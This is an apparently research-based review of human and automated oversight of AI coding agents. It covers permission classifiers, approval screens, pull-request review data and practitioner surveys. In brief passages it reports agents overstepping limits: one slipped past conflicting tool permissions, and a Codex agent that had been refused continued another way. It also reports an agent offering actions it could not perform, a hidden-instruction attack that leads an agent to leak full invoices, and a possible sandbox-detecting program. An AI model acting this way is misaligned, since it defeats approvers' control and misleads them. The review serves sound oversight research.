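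False alarms do less harm if the agent can keep working after a block. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The 17% figure comes from about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to recognise too.

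In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. In one example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the shared server. People could make the same mistake, but the user who wrote the request at least knows what it meant.

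Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real sessions from May and June 2026, using a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. If cautious developers kept manual approval for work on live systems, their sessions had more potential for serious harm regardless of the mode. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they can't be used to determine which mode causes more harm overall.

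Two independent evaluations, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found that auto mode missed dangerous actions when the request was ambiguous or the danger was in code that a command would run.

Users may not always know whether a person or a model approved an action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested five commercial agents and found that Claude's chat product sometimes let a model approve an action without telling the user, even under the setting "Needs approval". In one case, the model approved the creation of an email draft. That is fairly harmless, but a company that relies on human approval should check which actions people are actually asked to approve.

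### Showing what an action would do

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes old build files and rebuilds the program. What it deletes depends on a separate file, the Makefile. In one project it removes only the build files, while in another it removes the source code and its entire history, and even a careful reader could not tell which from the prompt.

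Two proposals from late 2026 give the approver information about an action's consequences. The first, a screen shown to human approvers, comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from a set of invoices. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the approver knows where the contents came from.

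The proposed screen shows the user's original restriction and a notice that the attachment contains raw invoice data, with links to the steps that support this. The information comes from software that tracks each file's origin, so the screen doesn't depend on the agent's own report.

Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, using one of four screens.

| What the approver saw | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
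|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The last two screens contained the same information, and the difference in unsafe approvals between them could be due to chance. After adjustment for the scenarios and other factors, the new screen's estimated effect was a 7.9-percentage-point reduction in unsafe approvals, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The new screen didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each screen.

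The test probably overstates how well all four screens work. People who find something wrong in every second request have a good reason to keep reading. A developer who sees one dangerous request a month would have much less reason, and the study did not test how long the benefit lasts under those conditions.

The second proposal, Wu and colleagues' system Caper, gives the evidence to a model instead of a person. Caper saves a copy of the agent's container, then runs the proposed command in the container with the network disconnected. It records which files the command changes, which protected files it reads and where it tries to connect, and condenses this into a report of a few kilobytes. The model compares the report with the user's task. If the model approves the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason.

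On 682 tasks in which a development request could lead to harm, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper, at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems, and 19.7% with no approval. In another 102 tasks, the danger was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these with Caper and at least 35.3% with the other systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

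That last figure is the most useful result, because it suggests that Caper was not simply refusing more often. The same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks without the report, and just as many when it had to predict a command's effects instead of observing them. But the report did not make up for a less capable approver. It cut that model's false alarms from 53.9% to 4.9%, while harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

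Caper works only when the sandbox can contain the effects of a trial run. It can delete a copied database and restore it, but it can't try out a payment or an email to a customer. For those actions, an approver still has to judge the request before anyone can observe the result. A malicious program might also detect the sandbox and delay its harmful behavior, a possibility Wu and colleagues did not test.

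### Which actions to put to a person

Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. It also acknowledges in its March post that switching to auto mode would arguably be a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action.

This advice could still be sound even though testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, because an engineer who is about to change a live database knows the system, expects danger and may have only one request to judge. Such a person can reasonably be expected to do much better than a tester on the fiftieth prompt of the day. None of these experiments tested that, so the advice rests more on common sense than on evidence.

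The 84% cut in prompts from sandboxing may not make developers read the remaining prompts more carefully. Yan's rule-writing group saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18 and still approved a larger share of the unrequested actions they saw.

Giving people better information is more promising, but it takes them time to review. Decisions took 33 seconds each with Hossain and colleagues' screen. At that rate, ten requests a day would take under six minutes, while 200 would take almost two hours. This supports Shi and DiFranzo's advice to save human attention for consequential steps that are hard to undo. Even with the best of the four screens, people approved nearly a quarter of the malicious requests, so access limits should still restrict the damage a wrong approval can do.

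A company can also test its own staff with planted requests like those in Anthropic's study. Thirty requests would be enough to distinguish a team that catches 80% of them from one that catches 20%, but too few to detect a small improvement. Approvers who know about the tests would probably read more carefully, which would be a benefit but would make the results a poor measure of how they behaved before.

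## What public code repositories show about final review

Pull requests leave a much fuller public record than permission prompts do. On GitHub, anyone can look up who proposed a change to an open-source project, who commented on it and whether the project merged it. Researchers have used these records to study final review in thousands of projects. However, the records contain only what people wrote and clicked, so they are a poor guide to how carefully reviewers read the changes.

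### How researchers identify agents' work

Most of this research uses *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened in 116,211 repositories. The agents are OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Cognition's Devin. A curated subset adds comments and reviews for 33,596 of the requests, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users, a rough measure of popularity).

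Agents usually leave traces that identify their pull requests. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Devin opens requests from its own account, Codex works on branches whose names start with "codex/", and Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". If a developer deletes that line, the request looks human-written. Misclassification also affects the human comparison group. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) had to remove 1,044 requests from AIDev's human sample because bots or agents had written them.

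Even a correct label leaves some doubt about who did the work. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, notes that many agent requests come from the account of a frequent contributor to the project. Comparisons of "agent" and "human" requests therefore compare requests that have a visible agent with requests that don't.

Codex opened about 65% of the curated requests, so an average over all five agents mostly reflects Codex. The agents also do different work. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), maintainers, the people who run a project, assign tasks to Copilot on GitHub, while developers start Codex, Cursor and Claude Code themselves. Bug fixes made up about 40% of Copilot's requests and 20% of Codex's, based on the counts in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026).

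The AIDev data end on 1 August 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then, so the exact rates below are probably out of date. The difficulties in interpreting them also apply to newer data.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Duma and colleagues found that 84% of the curated agent requests had no recorded review or had reviews only from agents. The counts in the paper's table confirm this figure, though a misprint in the text makes it look doubtful. The text gives 40% as the share of reviewed requests with both human and agent reviewers, which makes the shares add up to 109%. The table gives the correct share, 31%.

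The paper also covers projects that had both agent and human requests. The table below recalculates its counts as shares of all requests.

| Recorded reviewers | Agent requests, all projects | Agent requests, shared projects | Human requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and agents | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |

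In the shared projects, 69.9% of agent requests and 69.2% of human requests had no visible human reviewer. The 84% figure therefore reflects how these projects work more than how people treat agents. Many open-source projects merge changes without written discussion, including changes made by people.

Requests from humans were nearly three times as likely as requests from agents to have only human reviewers. On agents' requests, 26% of people's comments told an agent to do something, such as fix a failing check, compared with 2% on humans' requests.

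The 84% also includes any request that a maintainer read in full and approved without commenting, because Duma and colleagues count requests without comments as unreviewed. But they count a comment that says only "LGTM" (looks good to me) as human review. The share of requests that somebody read carefully could therefore be higher or lower than 16%.

More recent data suggest that human review has become more common. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full histories of projects in another public dataset. Among merged agent requests, the share without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to around 14% by early 2026, about the same share as for human requests. AIDev ends near the start of that decline.

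Automated review has also grown. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* reports that more than one in five code reviews on the site now involve an agent. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review had overtaken human review in repositories that adopted coding agents.

Reviews by AI agents are not always independent. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied comment threads attached to particular lines of code in 300 projects. An agent commented first on agent-written code in 928 threads, and in 94% of those it was reviewing its own code. Since models tend to favour their own output, such a review is probably worth less than one from a different model or a person.

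### Merge rates with human and automated reviewers

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared outcomes by type of reviewer in a set of 3,109 agent requests from AIDev. Projects merged 45% of the requests with only automated reviewers (127 of 281) and 68% of those with only human reviewers (804 of 1,176). Because automated reviewers never gave a formal verdict, the comparison draws only on the 2,456 requests that had comments but no verdict, and excludes those that a person had formally approved or sent back for changes.

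Merge rates are weak evidence for Chowdhury and colleagues' conclusion that automated reviewers cannot replace people, though the conclusion may be right. An automated reviewer typically comments on every pull request it is set up to check, while a person is more likely to comment on a change they want. If nobody wants a change, only the automated comment appears, and the pull request is later closed or forgotten. Human comments would then reflect interest in the change rather than cause it to be merged.

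Differences between projects may also explain the gap. Suppose one group of projects merges 80% of agent requests and another merges 40%, regardless of who reviews them. If 70% of the requests with human reviewers are in the first group, their overall merge rate is 68% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40%). If only 12.5% of the requests with automated reviewers are in that group, their rate is 45%. This matches the published gap, even though the type of reviewer has no effect in this example. Differences between agents or types of task could produce the same result.

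The paper's proposed explanation is that automated reviewers bury useful comments in noise. Of the 98 requests that had only automated reviewers and were closed without merging, 59 had serious technical points in less than a third of their comments. But the researchers did not examine the comments on the 127 merged requests, which may have been just as noisy. Also, the most common automated reviewer among the 98 was GitHub's security scanner, a much narrower tool than a general code reviewer.

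Zhong and colleagues give better evidence of whether automated comments are useful, because they checked what happened to each suggested edit. Developers adopted 56.5% of the edits suggested by people and 16.6% of those suggested by agents. Most of the agents' suggestions were for code written by people.

But agents made far more suggestions, 88,011 compared with 25,673. By these rates, developers adopted about 14,600 edits from agents and 14,500 from people, but they also had to deal with, or ignore, about 73,000 agent suggestions that they didn't use. Adoption doesn't prove that an edit was an improvement, and the agents' adopted suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than people's did.

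### How much revision the changes need

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*. They matched 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in 157 projects to 567 that the same developers made in the same projects without it. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent pull requests and 91.0% of the others. The median time to merge was just over an hour for both.

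Revision after submission is a normal part of review, and merged agent requests needed it only slightly more often than human ones (45.1% compared with 41.5%). The size of the changes did not differ significantly between the two groups. Almost half of the revised agent requests needed a bug fix, and 29% needed changes to documentation.

Matching by developer rules out the possibility that the merge rate is lower because less experienced people use agents, but the changes themselves also differed. The median agent request added 48 lines, compared with 24 for human requests, and 40% of agent requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12% of human requests. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger requests met more resistance. The seven-point gap may therefore partly reflect how much developers asked Claude Code to do at once, which they could fix by assigning narrower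 tasks.

Developers could also discard bad attempts before anyone else saw them, so the 83.8% is not the agent's success rate. The requests date from February to April 2025, the first months after Claude Code's release, when its users were probably more enthusiastic than average.

Zhong and colleagues found that discussion threads were 11.8% longer when people reviewed AI-written code than when they reviewed human-written code. The average thread on human-written code had 1.76 comments, so the difference is about one extra comment in every five threads. The comment counts include the agent's own replies, so the difference is a poor estimate of reviewers' time.

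Some of the extra discussion was wasted. In one thread, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, then said it could not. The thread ran to 16 comments, and the reviewer eventually asked the agent to say when it couldn't do something instead of offering to do it.

### Why merging is a poor measure of quality

Many studies treat a merged pull request as a success and a rejected one as a failure. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) tested this by reading 717 closed pull requests by hand, from a set of 9,799 that they describe as human-reviewed.

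Of the 353 rejected requests, 35.7% had a visible fault, such as a failed test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as somebody else having already solved the problem or the request having only been a test. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Peralta and colleagues conclude that agents' mistakes were not the main cause of rejection, but such mistakes accounted for 53% of the rejections with a visible reason, and the reasons for the other rejections are unknown.

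In the Claude Code study, maintainers closed an even larger share of rejected requests without explanation, 64% of 92. They explicitly cited a lack of confidence in AI-written code in only one rejection.

A merge is weak evidence of how much a person contributed. Of the 364 merged requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 79.1% had no visible feedback followed by changes. In 7.7%, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 7.7%, the reviewer repaired it directly. The rest were unclear. The table shows how much this varied by agent, along with the merge rates in the larger set.

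| Agent | Merged, of all 9,799 | Hand-read merges with visible revision by or for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 71% | 1 of 33 |
| OpenAI Codex | 71% | 1 of 167 |
| Claude Code | 61% | 0 of 8 |
| GitHub Copilot | 59% | 29 of 49 |
| Devin | 54% | 25 of 107 |

Codex might have a high merge rate because its work was better, because its users asked for easier tasks, or because they merged with less scrutiny. The developer who starts Codex can often review and merge the result alone, while a Copilot pull request is more likely to go through a project's normal discussion. Merge rates alone don't show which explanation is correct, so there is reason for caution when a company reports only how many agent changes it merges.

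Merged code can also have faults that the reviewer accepted or overlooked. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran a code-quality program on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, before and after each merge. They found that merging did not reliably indicate good quality. Some agents seemed to introduce many more problems than others, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the size of the changes.

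### How studies of the same requests disagree

In July 2026, Agarwal and colleagues compared studies of agent pull requests and found contradictory results on basic questions. Some studies found that agents' changes were larger than people's, and others found that they were smaller. Some found lower acceptance rates for agents, while another found higher rates for Claude Code and Codex. Many of these studies used AIDev, but they chose different agents, projects and popularity cutoffs.

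These choices can change the merge rate considerably, even for a single agent. Projects merged 84% of the Claude Code pull requests in the study by Watanabe and colleagues, but 61% of those in the set used by Peralta and colleagues. The first study included projects with as few as 10 stars and only developers who also had comparable human pull requests, while the second required at least 500 stars. Each figure describes its own sample rather than Claude Code's merge rate in general.

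Estimates of human review depend as much on how studies define it as on which requests they sample. Peralta and colleagues kept 89% of closed requests as "human-reviewed", whereas Duma and colleagues found visible human participation in only 16% of the curated requests. The higher star requirement cannot plausibly explain this gap. The filter behind the 89% probably removed requests that only bots had reviewed but kept many with no review at all, since a third of the hand-read rejections had neither comments nor failed checks.

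Agarwal and colleagues found that agent requests got more independent review than human requests if the agent counted as the author, but less if the developer counted as the author and the agent as a tool. The definition matters when a developer asks an agent for a change, reads the result and merges it, because the developer is an independent reviewer only if the agent is the author. For 40.1% of agent requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The corresponding figure for human requests was 21.5%.

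The second definition is better for judging safety, because the developer who wrote the task may repeat their own misunderstanding when checking the result. For the same reason, GitHub does not count that developer's approval of Copilot's work.

The evidence is also mixed on whether oversight is weakening. Human review had returned by early 2026, but Yu and colleagues found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both could be true if more agent requests now get a human reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely, much as people did with repeated permission prompts.

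### What tests and reviewers miss

Public records rarely show whether a merged change should have been merged. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this question by asking four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes as they would review real pull requests, without telling them which changes came from an AI. The changes were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests.

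The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR used this as a baseline, so a model's acceptance rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards, but others did not solve the problem or broke other code.

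The comparison partly disadvantaged the agents, which had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work during review. It also favored them in one way, because the maintainers had to overlook missing tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Its code was noticeably better than its predecessor's, so the share of unacceptable changes is probably lower now. The study still shows why a team should not merge every change that passes its tests.

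In the baseline, maintainers accepted 68% of 47 changes that their own projects had already accepted. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 54% and 80%. The maintainers also lacked the usual automated checks. But even a rate of 80% would mean that the outcome of a review depends considerably on who does it and when.

Some problems may be hard to notice because each change looks fine by itself. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated whether agents write new code for something the project can already do. Such duplicates cause trouble when a developer fixes a bug in one copy without knowing about the other.

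The researchers used a model to turn each function, a named piece of code that does one job, into a list of numbers representing what it does. They then compared every new function in a pull request with the project's existing functions and scored the request by the highest similarity. The average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. More traditional measures, such as the number of lines added, hardly differed between the two.

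The redundancy data all came from 617 requests in one project, crewAI. The paper also doesn't explain how requests that added no functions were scored. If those requests scored zero, agents could have a higher average simply because they add functions more often. The result is a good reason to look for duplicates, but it doesn't establish that agents are "nearly twice as redundant" in general.

Huang and colleagues also ran an emotion classifier on reviewers' comments in a larger set of Python projects. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted, than comments on people's pull requests. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. However, they did not test whether the most redundant pull requests received the friendliest comments, and reviewers may see little point in getting angry at a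 program. GitHub's review guide cites the paper as showing that reviewers feel better about approving agents' code, but the study measured the tone of comments, not reviewers' confidence in their approvals.

Farrag found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests named something in the project outside the proposed change, such as an existing function the agent could have used. The true share is probably higher, because the method missed many references. The share showed no robust difference between agents' and humans' pull requests. If agents duplicated code much more often than humans and reviewers noticed, such comments should be more common on agents' work. Either reviewers miss many of the duplicates, or the finding from crewAI doesn't hold for most projects.

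Either way, GitHub advises reviewers to search the project for an equivalent when an agent adds a helper function, and to block any change that removes or skips tests without a good reason. It also recommends requiring a new test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Such a test would have exposed an agent that claimed to fix a bug without doing so, but it can't detect damage elsewhere in the product.

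### Fixes and changes after merging

Faults that get past review may lead to repairs later. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged requests for 30 days and looked for bug fixes that edited at least one of the same files. Many of these fixes were unrelated to the earlier change, so the researchers had a model judge whether each one repaired it. They compared samples of the model's verdicts with human labels and found that it was right about roughly 90% of the fixes it identified as repairs.

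| | Agent merges | Human merges |
|---|---|---|
| Merged requests | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a possible fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a confirmed fix | 3.68% | 2.34% |

Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. Overall, agent merges had about 13 more fixes per 1,000 merges. This suggests somewhat more faults get through review in agents' work, although confirmed fixes were uncommon in both groups.

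The count includes only faults that someone found and repaired within a month, so the true defect rates are higher. The count may also partly reflect how people work with agents. The agent that wrote the original change also opened 70% of the confirmed fixes. A developer using an agent might merge a first version quickly and send a correction an hour later, while one working by hand would correct the first request before merging it. That would produce more recorded fixes without more lasting faults.

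Other researchers measure how long merged lines survive before someone changes them. Their results also conflict. One study found that human-written lines lasted longer than lines from any agent it covered, while another found no significant difference in survival but more bug-fixing changes to agents' code. Survival is also an ambiguous measure, since a line may stay unchanged because it works well or because nobody uses that part of the product.

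In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) investigated how much of the disagreement comes from measurement. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged requests in 215 projects and repeated the analysis in 88 ways, varying choices such as whether to count by line or by request.

Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot in this sample, generally lasted longer than human code, and analytical choices mainly affected the size of the difference. For Devin, which works more independently, the result itself depended on those choices. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses that compared code across projects found that people or agents changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But one commit often changes hundreds of lines in a project at once, so those lines are not independent evidence. After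 the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses found a difference, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random. Comparisons within the same project found no difference.

People made most of the later changes to agents' code under every definition that Rahman and colleagues tried. This is compatible with agents opening most of the confirmed fixes, because developers also change code to add features, reorganise it or adapt it to other changes. Even when an agent repairs its own mistakes in the first month, developers have to understand its code well enough to build on it.

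## Surveys and interviews with teams that deploy agents

Public repositories show whether someone approved a change but rarely why, and they leave out most of what companies do in private. Surveys and interviews can cover those reasons and that private work, and they also include work outside software. Their main weakness is that people may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

### Agents that reached deployment

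In the broadest of these studies, *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, between April and November 2025. The main survey results cover only the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so most figures rest on fewer than 86 answers.

| Finding | Share | Answers |
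|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 (survey) |
| The agent runs fewer than 5 steps | 47% | 60 (survey) |
| People check whether outputs are correct | 74% | 31 (survey) |
| Another model judges the outputs | 52% | 31 (survey) |
| The agent follows a fixed workflow | 80% | 20 (interviews) |

The 74% is based on 31 answers, so the true share could plausibly lie between 57% and 86%. Respondents could select several methods, so the figure measures how many teams used human evaluation and doesn't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that these teams "depend primarily" on it.

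In a fixed workflow, developers set the order of the tasks in advance and the agent works within each one. One team's agent prepares requests for insurers to approve a patient's treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks.

The 68% figure is less informative about safety than it looks because it doesn't separate agents that must stop and wait for approval from agents that stop within ten steps for other reasons. Some teams capped the number of steps to keep the agent from taking too long, and an agent with a short task may finish within ten steps.

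### The limits teams chose

Six of the 20 interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these teams has an agent that diagnoses failures in live systems, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and engineers decide whether to carry it out. That team also put wrapper interfaces around its production tools to hide their inner workings from the agent. Three teams used sandboxes to keep agents away from live systems, with software checks before any change reached production. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but found that the agent could get around those restrictions when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

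These limits cover at most ten of the 20 teams, though others may have had limits that the paper doesn't count. Teams seem to have chosen the limits mainly for reliability. When Pan and colleagues asked survey respondents to rank their challenges, 38% ranked technical performance first, 17% compliance and user trust, and 3% governance. Interviewed teams described security largely as a by-product of designs such as read-only access.

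Read-only access is weak protection for data, because an agent can still leak what it reads. About 69% of the surveyed systems retrieved confidential or sensitive information. Teams handled privacy mainly through contracts that forbid model providers to train on their data, but these contracts would not stop a prompt injection.

Only one team let its agent explore freely. The agent converts code to newer versions of Spark, a data-processing system, and works entirely inside a sandbox that mirrors the real environment. The team merges the code only after software has verified it. This is only one case, but it suggests that a team can allow an agent more freedom when the sandbox contains its mistakes and good automated checks can find them.

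### Why deployed systems look alike

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams make agents reliable by restricting them. The teams gave this explanation, and it is plausible, but the study has no comparable data on failed projects, so it can't show that restrictions helped the others succeed.

Suppose 100 companies each try to build an agent, 70 with a short, fixed workflow and 30 with a long, open-ended one, and half of each group succeed. Then 35 of the 50 deployed agents, or 70%, would have short workflows, even though workflow length had no effect on success. Short workflows would be more common only because more companies tried them.

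The survey also includes some prototypes and research systems, and agents ran for more steps in the full sample than in the deployed systems alone. The researchers interpret this as teams reducing autonomy before deployment, but they did not follow projects over time. Some prototypes may have been abandoned, and others may have reached users later with the same autonomy.

The sample is also narrow because the researchers recruited through their own networks and agent development events, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. Many of the interviewed teams used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, which are far behind current models. The paper warns against treating its percentages as fixed estimates.

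### Adoption in 2026

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents to an April survey used agents at work every day, up from 14% in the company's 2025 survey.

Agents have not necessarily become more autonomous as their use has grown. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners from 12 companies. It rates each company on a scale from level 0, where employees use their own AI tools, to level 5, where agents monitor, repair and rewrite software by themselves. Seven companies were at level 1, where the company provides AI assistants, and four were at level 2, where agents handle bounded tasks such as reviewing code or analysing logs. The remaining company was at level 3, where several agents share work under human direction.

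All the level 2 companies required a person to verify the agents' work. Interviewees trusted this review more than any automated check, but it limited how much agent output a company could use. One safety-regulated company required two people for each code review. In a safety-regulated company at level 2, an experimental group of agents assessed the risks of malfunctions, and a person judged only the final result. The company could not use this system for safety-related work because nobody could document the limits of the agents' behaviour.

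The ratings may be too low for four of the large companies, because each had only one interviewee, who might not know what other departments do. The study also recruited people who already knew about AI, so typical companies may be less advanced than those in the study.

Companies that develop the most capable models have moved much further from close human oversight. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. From this and the rate of flagging, the paper estimates that people review at most about 0.0001% of agent activity. This figure isn't directly comparable with the step limits in the 2025 survey, and it doesn't measure how many finished changes a person checked, but it shows that the 2025 pattern was not permanent.

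### What developers say about permissions

*Let the Agent Do It?* combined 18 interviews, held between June and August 2026, with a survey in which 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. But on a question about permissions in general, 70.1% said they pay close attention, so the answers evidently depend a good deal on the wording.

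About half of users say they read requests carefully. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's test with planted commands, in which only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The testers were different people working on an unfamiliar project, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how much users exaggerate. Recorded approval rates of 93% to 97% are compatible with the survey answers, because most requests may be harmless.

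In the survey, 61.7% of practitioners said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give it full administrator rights. These limits may also be less strict at work than in a questionnaire. In Yan's experiment, people sometimes approved actions they had earlier ruled out.

One interviewee rejected several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Refusing one command leaves an agent free to try another, so a user who wants to rule out an entire approach needs the software to enforce that limit.

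*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and asked about both finished code and permission requests. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who review code carefully may therefore still pay little attention to the actions the agent took to produce it.

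Approving without close review can be sensible for a familiar command, but 21% of respondents often did so when an agent asked to read passwords or other sensitive files. Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They needed to adjust for this because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

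Online surveys about AI now have the added problem that AI may answer them. The researchers received 583 submissions and kept 203 after screening. They excluded one partly because an answer began "A strong survey response would be:". The screening may have missed some fake responses, and it probably removed some honest people who hurried.

### Shortcuts in checking finished work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers supervised agents in four ways: setting limits beforehand, planning the task with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. They rarely watched agents work, and the researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. The finding may therefore not hold for an agent that works all day.

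Reviewing the result was the most discussed form of supervision, and developers had found four shortcuts for it:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The last shortcut is the most worrying, because it removes scrutiny where the reviewer is least able to notice a mistake. One developer released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when the answers agreed. That confidence is reasonable only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes, and models often make the same ones.

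Developers reviewed the agent's work more closely when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. This seems fair, since a reviewer who asks for one correction may have to reread the whole change in case the agent altered something else. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the shortcuts may partly reflect that company's tools and habits.

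### Why reviewers put off AI-written changes

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. Reviewers seldom rejected these requests on principle, but they objected when the submitter left them to work out what the code was for and whether it worked. The paper calls this burden "reviewability debt".

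Before starting a review, 66.5% wanted the automated checks to pass and 56.9% wanted a clear description. The most common reason to postpone or skip a review was a vague, generic description (64.9%), followed by very large changes that had not been split up and missing tests for changed behaviour (51.0% each). These answers may explain some of the rejected pull requests for which Peralta and colleagues found no visible reason, since a reviewer frustrated by a vague description can close the request without commenting.

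Respondents found AI-written changes less acceptable than human-written ones, even when the AI-written changes passed the checks. The table shows the share of respondents who would be likely to accept a change without further explanation.

| Type of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Extra tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Reorganised code that should behave as before | 52.3% | 19.7% |
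| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

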